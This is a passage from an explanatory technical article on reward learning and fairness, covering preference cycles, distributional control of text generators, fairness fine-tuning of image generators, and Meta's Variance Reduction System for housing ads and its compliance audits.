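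Pooled choices can also form a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which the first response beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each with probability ⅔. No single score can explain these choices, because it would make the log odds around the cycle add up to 0, and they add up to 3 ln 2.

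Dong and colleagues divide the avoidable loss of a reward model into two parts. One comes from features too coarse to tell options apart, and the other from pooled preferences that no score can fit. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second by exposing more conflicts between preferences. In tests on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, an intermediate number of features often worked best. Adding running totals therefore fixes the misfit caused by a shared preference for evenness, but it can't resolve disagreements among raters about who should get the help.

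A cycle doesn't prove that people have inconsistent values, either. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that when choices split near 50–50, the options may be close or people may have missed an important difference. Unevenness is easy to miss in a long run because people can see it only by adding up the effects over time.

Suppose schedule X is the most even, then Y, then Z. Viewers barely notice X's advantages, so X beats Y in only 52 per cent of comparisons and Z in 55 per cent. Y's advantage over Z is obvious, so Y beats Z in 73 per cent. The majority picks the more even schedule in every pair, but Y's average win rate is about 60 per cent and X's is about 54, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each pair ranks Y first.

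Xing found cycles larger than chance would explain in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. Xing also proved that comparison labels alone can't separate what people value from what they notice. If people are half as attentive to a difference, detecting it takes about four times as many labels. Showing everyone's totals next to each run may therefore help more than collecting extra labels.

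## Evenness over many outputs and users: text generators, image generators and ad delivery

Showing people everyone's totals helps when the unevenness lies within a run. But a text generator produces one text per run, usually for one user, so its unevenness may exist only across runs. For example, a biography of a man is as acceptable as one of a woman, so if 93 of every 100 biographies are about men, the fault lies in the collection rather than in any single biography.

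### Why a score for each text can't set a share

If a biography of a woman earns more reward than one of a man, the best generator writes only about women, and if it earns less, only about men. If they earn the same, every split between women and men earns the same reward, as every policy did for the truck when East and West had equal weights. A designer who wants an even split prefers a mixture of the all-women and all-men generators to either one alone, so this preference fails the coin-toss test.

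The designer could add memory, as with the two-day assistant, and reward the generator for writing about whichever group is behind. But a generator normally writes each text without any record of what it wrote for other users. The alternative is to score several texts together. Suppose each biography is about a woman with probability s, independently of the others. If k of n biographies are about women and the cost is (k/n − ½)², the expected cost is

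(s − ½)² + s(1 − s)/n = (1 − 1/n)(s − ½)² + 1/(4n).

With n = 1, the expected cost is ¼ whatever the share s. With n = 2 or more, the expected cost is a curved function of the generator's probabilities and is lowest at s = ½, so scoring two texts together is enough to favor an even split.

### Choosing the whole distribution

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, were early to train a language model towards a share. They distinguish "pointwise" constraints, such as that every text be about sport, from "distributional" ones, such as that half of the texts mention a woman. Many distributions over texts meet a given set of constraints. Their method picks the one closest to the starting model p₀, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

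KL(p‖p₀) = Σₓ p(x) log( p(x)/p₀(x) ).

This is 0 when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. If φ(x) is 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 for any other, the closest distribution is

p\*(x) = p₀(x) e^(λφ(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every biography of a woman becomes more likely by the same factor relative to every biography of a man, and nothing else changes. The starting model, a version of GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia biographies, wrote about women 7.4 per cent of the time. An even split therefore requires a factor of 12.5, or λ = 2.53.

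The formula gives the relative probability of any two texts but doesn't provide a way to generate them. In a second stage, Khalifa and colleagues therefore train a generator to approximate p\*. They sample texts from a model and give more weight to those that are more probable under p\* than under that model. Whenever the generator becomes a closer match to p\* than the model used for sampling, it replaces that model.

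| Biographies about | Before | After | Target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 7.4% | 36.7% | 50% |
| Science | 1.5% | 20.1% | 40% |
| Art | 10.9% | 31.6% | 40% |
| Business | 10.9% | 10.2% | 10% |
| Sports | 19.5% | 11.9% | 10% |

The row for women comes from one experiment and the four professions from another. Most of the shortfall probably arises in the second stage, which the researchers call the harder one. But they also stopped solving for λ once the squared error fell below 0.01, which allows a single share to be off by up to 10 percentage points.

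They also tested what happens when a designer has the right distribution but uses it as a reward. The task was to write very positive texts. When they rewarded each text with its (unnormalised) target probability, the trained model wrote "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" in all 10,000 samples. Expected reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the scores come from a distribution over varied texts.

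### An apparent exception

Developers who fine-tune a language model with a reward often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The generator π then maximises

E_π[R(x)] − β KL(π‖p₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With this objective, a score for each text can produce any target distribution p\*, provided p₀ gives some probability to every text that p\* does. The designer sets

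R(x) = β log( p\*(x)/p₀(x) ).

Substituting this and writing out the penalty gives

β E_π[ log(p\*(x)/p₀(x)) − log(π(x)/p₀(x)) ].

The two p₀ terms cancel, leaving

−β E_π[ log(π(x)/p\*(x)) ] = −β KL(π‖p\*).

This is at most 0, and it is 0 only when π = p\*, so the target is the only optimum. For the biographies, R(x) is βλφ(x) minus a constant. A bonus of 2.53 for each biography of a woman, with β = 1, therefore produces an even split:

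| Share about women | Expected reward | Penalty | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.4% (no change) | −0.43 | 0 | −0.43 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 100% | 1.91 | 2.60 | −0.69 |

The values in the reward column alone are still highest for writing only about women. The even split scores best overall because the penalty rises more and more steeply as the share moves away from 7.4 per cent. The penalty is a curved function of how often the generator produces each text, so the whole objective is a nonlinear occupancy objective, which needs a changing reward or a similar method. The designer can't fold the penalty into a fixed reward because its term for each text, β log(π(x)/p₀(x)), depends on the generator's current probabilities.

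The bonus also doesn't specify a target share on its own, because the best share of women depends on the penalty and the starting model. With the bonus still at 2.53, halving β raises the best share to 93 per cent, and doubling β lowers it to 22 per cent. If the starting model writes about women 20 per cent of the time, the same bonus with β = 1 leads to 76 per cent. The designer therefore has to recalculate the reward whenever the penalty or the starting model changes.

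Training may also stop far from the optimum. Khalifa and colleagues compared their method with others, including one that used a yes-or-no reward and a KL penalty. In the test where texts had to be very positive, two sentences made up about 80 per cent of that method's 10,000 samples. The exact optimum would have kept the starting model's relative probabilities among the texts that qualified, so the collapse probably came from the training rather than the objective.

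### Image generators

In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) train the image generator Stable Diffusion by scoring its images in batches. The model produces a batch of faces for an occupation, and a classifier estimates, for example, each face's gender. The method draws a set of labels from the target distribution and assigns them to the images so that the images have to change as little as possible. Averaging over many draws gives each image a target label, and training moves the image towards that label if it is certain enough. An image of a man may therefore stay as it is in one batch but move towards a woman's face in another, depending on the other images. Other terms in the objective keep each image similar to the one the original model would have made.

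They trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others, measuring the average difference between groups' shares of the images for each occupation. When they trained for gender and race together, the gender gap fell from 0.67 (a split of about 83 to 17) to 0.16 (58 to 42), and the race gap, over four broad categories, fell from 0.42 to 0.09. Some of what remains is chance, because they generated between 60 and 160 images per occupation, and with that few, even a perfectly balanced generator would show an average gender gap of 0.06 to 0.10.

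Evenness should be measured separately for each occupation, because a generator that showed every nurse as a woman and every engineer as a man could still be even overall. Making one attribute even also doesn't make others even. Training for race alone left a gender gap of 0.74, slightly larger than before. Training for gender and race together reduced the share of faces that the classifier labelled old from 20.2 to 14.7 per cent. Shen and colleagues then added a target of 25 per cent for old faces and reached 24.8. They applied this target within each combination of gender and race, so that the model couldn't meet it by making, say, the white women young and the Black men old.

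All of this depends on the classifier being right. When the researchers fine-tuned the part of the model that forms the image, instead of the part that interprets the prompt, the classifier labeled some faces as the intended gender even though they didn't look that way to people. The improvement was smaller on 40 prompts with more varied wording, where the race gap fell only from 0.39 to 0.30.

### Housing ads at Meta

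An ad platform can count who has seen an ad while it runs for hours or days, which gives it a record that a text generator usually lacks. Meta built a system that uses such counts after a lawsuit. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's case page on *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the government alleged in June 2022 that Meta's algorithms for choosing who sees housing ads relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act, such as race and sex. Meta denied wrongdoing (Reuters, 2022) but agreed to pay a $115,054 penalty and change how it delivers these ads.

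The result is the Variance Reduction System, which Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), all at Meta, describe in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*. It compares two distributions. One is the eligible audience's split by gender or estimated race, with each person weighted by how many ads of any kind they have recently seen. The other is the split of this ad's impressions, meaning the times it has appeared on someone's screen. The measure of unevenness is

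½ Σᵢ | eligible shareᵢ − delivered shareᵢ |.

If the eligible split between men and women is 50–50 and the delivered split is 40–60, the measure is 10 per cent, because moving a tenth of the impressions would make the splits match. Meta calls this "variance", but it isn't statistical variance, so "mismatch" is clearer.

Ads compete in an auction for each space on a user's screen. The system's controller can multiply the advertiser's bid, which makes the ad more or less likely to win. Its state contains a summary of the user's activity, which leaves out gender and race, and a record of which groups the ad has so far over- or underserved. The reward arrives after every k impressions:

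R = −Σᵢ sign(vᵢ) × (new impressions for group i),

where vᵢ is the group's delivered share minus its eligible share at the start of the batch. Suppose women are underserved and seven of the next ten impressions go to women. The reward is 7 − 3 = 4. If men had been underserved, the same ten impressions would have earned −4.

This reward has an added memory that holds only the sign of each group's mismatch, so the reward is the same whether women are 1 point or 20 points short. The controller works much like a thermostat, pushing in one direction until the sign changes. The reward doesn't include the goal itself, which is a small mismatch for most ads.

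The measurements are coarse to protect privacy. Meta doesn't store users' race, so it estimates race from surnames and postcodes. It also adds random noise to the counts and updates them only in batches. The controller receives only a total for k people, never an individual's group. To learn from these totals, Timmaraju and colleagues train a neural network to score each user so that the scores in a batch add up to the batch's reward. When women are underserved, each impression adds +1 to the reward if it goes to a woman and −1 if it goes to a man, so the network in effect learns to estimate gender from activity.

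Separate controllers for gender and race vote on each bid, and the system doesn't raise the bid if they disagree. In a two-week trial, the share of housing ads with a mismatch above 10 per cent fell by 76 per cent for gender and 54 per cent for estimated race. When the system could raise bids but not lower them, the share fell by 54 per cent for gender and 30 per cent for estimated race.

### The targets and the compliance record

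In January 2023 the government and Meta agreed on targets for the percentage of housing ads with a mismatch of at most 10 or 5 per cent. Meta proposed a consulting firm, Guidehouse, as independent reviewer, and the Justice Department consented. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these results for May to August 2024:

| Mismatch | Target, ads with 300+ impressions | Result | Target, ads with over 1,000 | Result |
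| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex, at most 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, and Guidehouse's own calculations matched Meta's figures exactly. But Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta had supplied for each ad, so the match mainly confirms the arithmetic. To examine how those totals were produced, Guidehouse had to use synthetic data. It found, for example, that the results were sensitive to the level of confidence Meta required in a race estimate before counting someone in a group, and that the counts omitted some impressions. It judged that none of this affected compliance.

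According to the U.S. Department of Justice's press release *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, court oversight was to last until 27 June 2026. That date has passed, and Meta may or may not still use the system. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by Guidehouse. The results above come from the fifth.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system without Meta's data. They bought 36 pairs of ads for things like golf, a hair product and university courses, and labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the system on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the mismatch was above 10 per cent without the system and below 10 per cent with it. With the system on, it was below 5 per cent in 15 of those pairs.

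The researchers didn't know the eligible split, so they estimated it by averaging the results of the ads run with the system on. This makes those ads look close to the target almost by construction. Even so, the system brought ads that would normally attract very different audiences to nearly the same split, which is good evidence that it works.

Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, with weaker results. Without the system, 60 to 65 per cent of the hair-product ad's audience was Black. The figure was about 43 per cent when the ad was labelled as housing, but still 55 to 60 per cent when it was labelled as employment or credit.

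### What matching group shares means for individuals

Delivery was more even with the system on, but the ads in Imana and colleagues' test reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and reaching a given number of people cost 12 per cent more. In four of six comparisons for the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it. The mismatch depends only on shares, so halving everyone's impressions leaves it unchanged, just as cutting (2, 4, 6) to (2, 2, 2) brings an inequality index to zero. This loss isn't inevitable, because Imana and colleagues also tried splitting an ad's budget, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost less.

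The targets also count impressions instead of people. Imana and colleagues point out that showing an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly even. The targets also give every ad equal weight, however many impressions it receives. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the 19 per cent with the most impressions received 79 per cent of the total. If housing ads are similar, Meta could meet the 81 per cent target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected, though there is no evidence that it did so.

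Timmaraju and colleagues argue that matching the shares gives every eligible person an equal chance of seeing an ad, whatever their gender or race. But matching equalises at most the average chances of groups, and not always those. If there are as many men as women but men see twice as many ads overall, the target gives men two thirds of the ad's impressions, so the average man sees it twice as often as the average woman.

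As with the simulated bank's loans, matching the groups doesn't protect individuals within them. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women, who all see the same number of ads overall, are eligible for each of 100 housing ads, and the platform shows every housing ad once to the same 500 men and 500 women. Every ad has a mismatch of 0, yet half of the people never see a housing ad. Imana and colleagues recommend counting the people reached in each group, but that wouldn't reveal the problem either, because each ad reaches equal numbers of men and women. The platform would have to count how many of the housing ads each person sees, which it could do without knowing anyone's race or gender.
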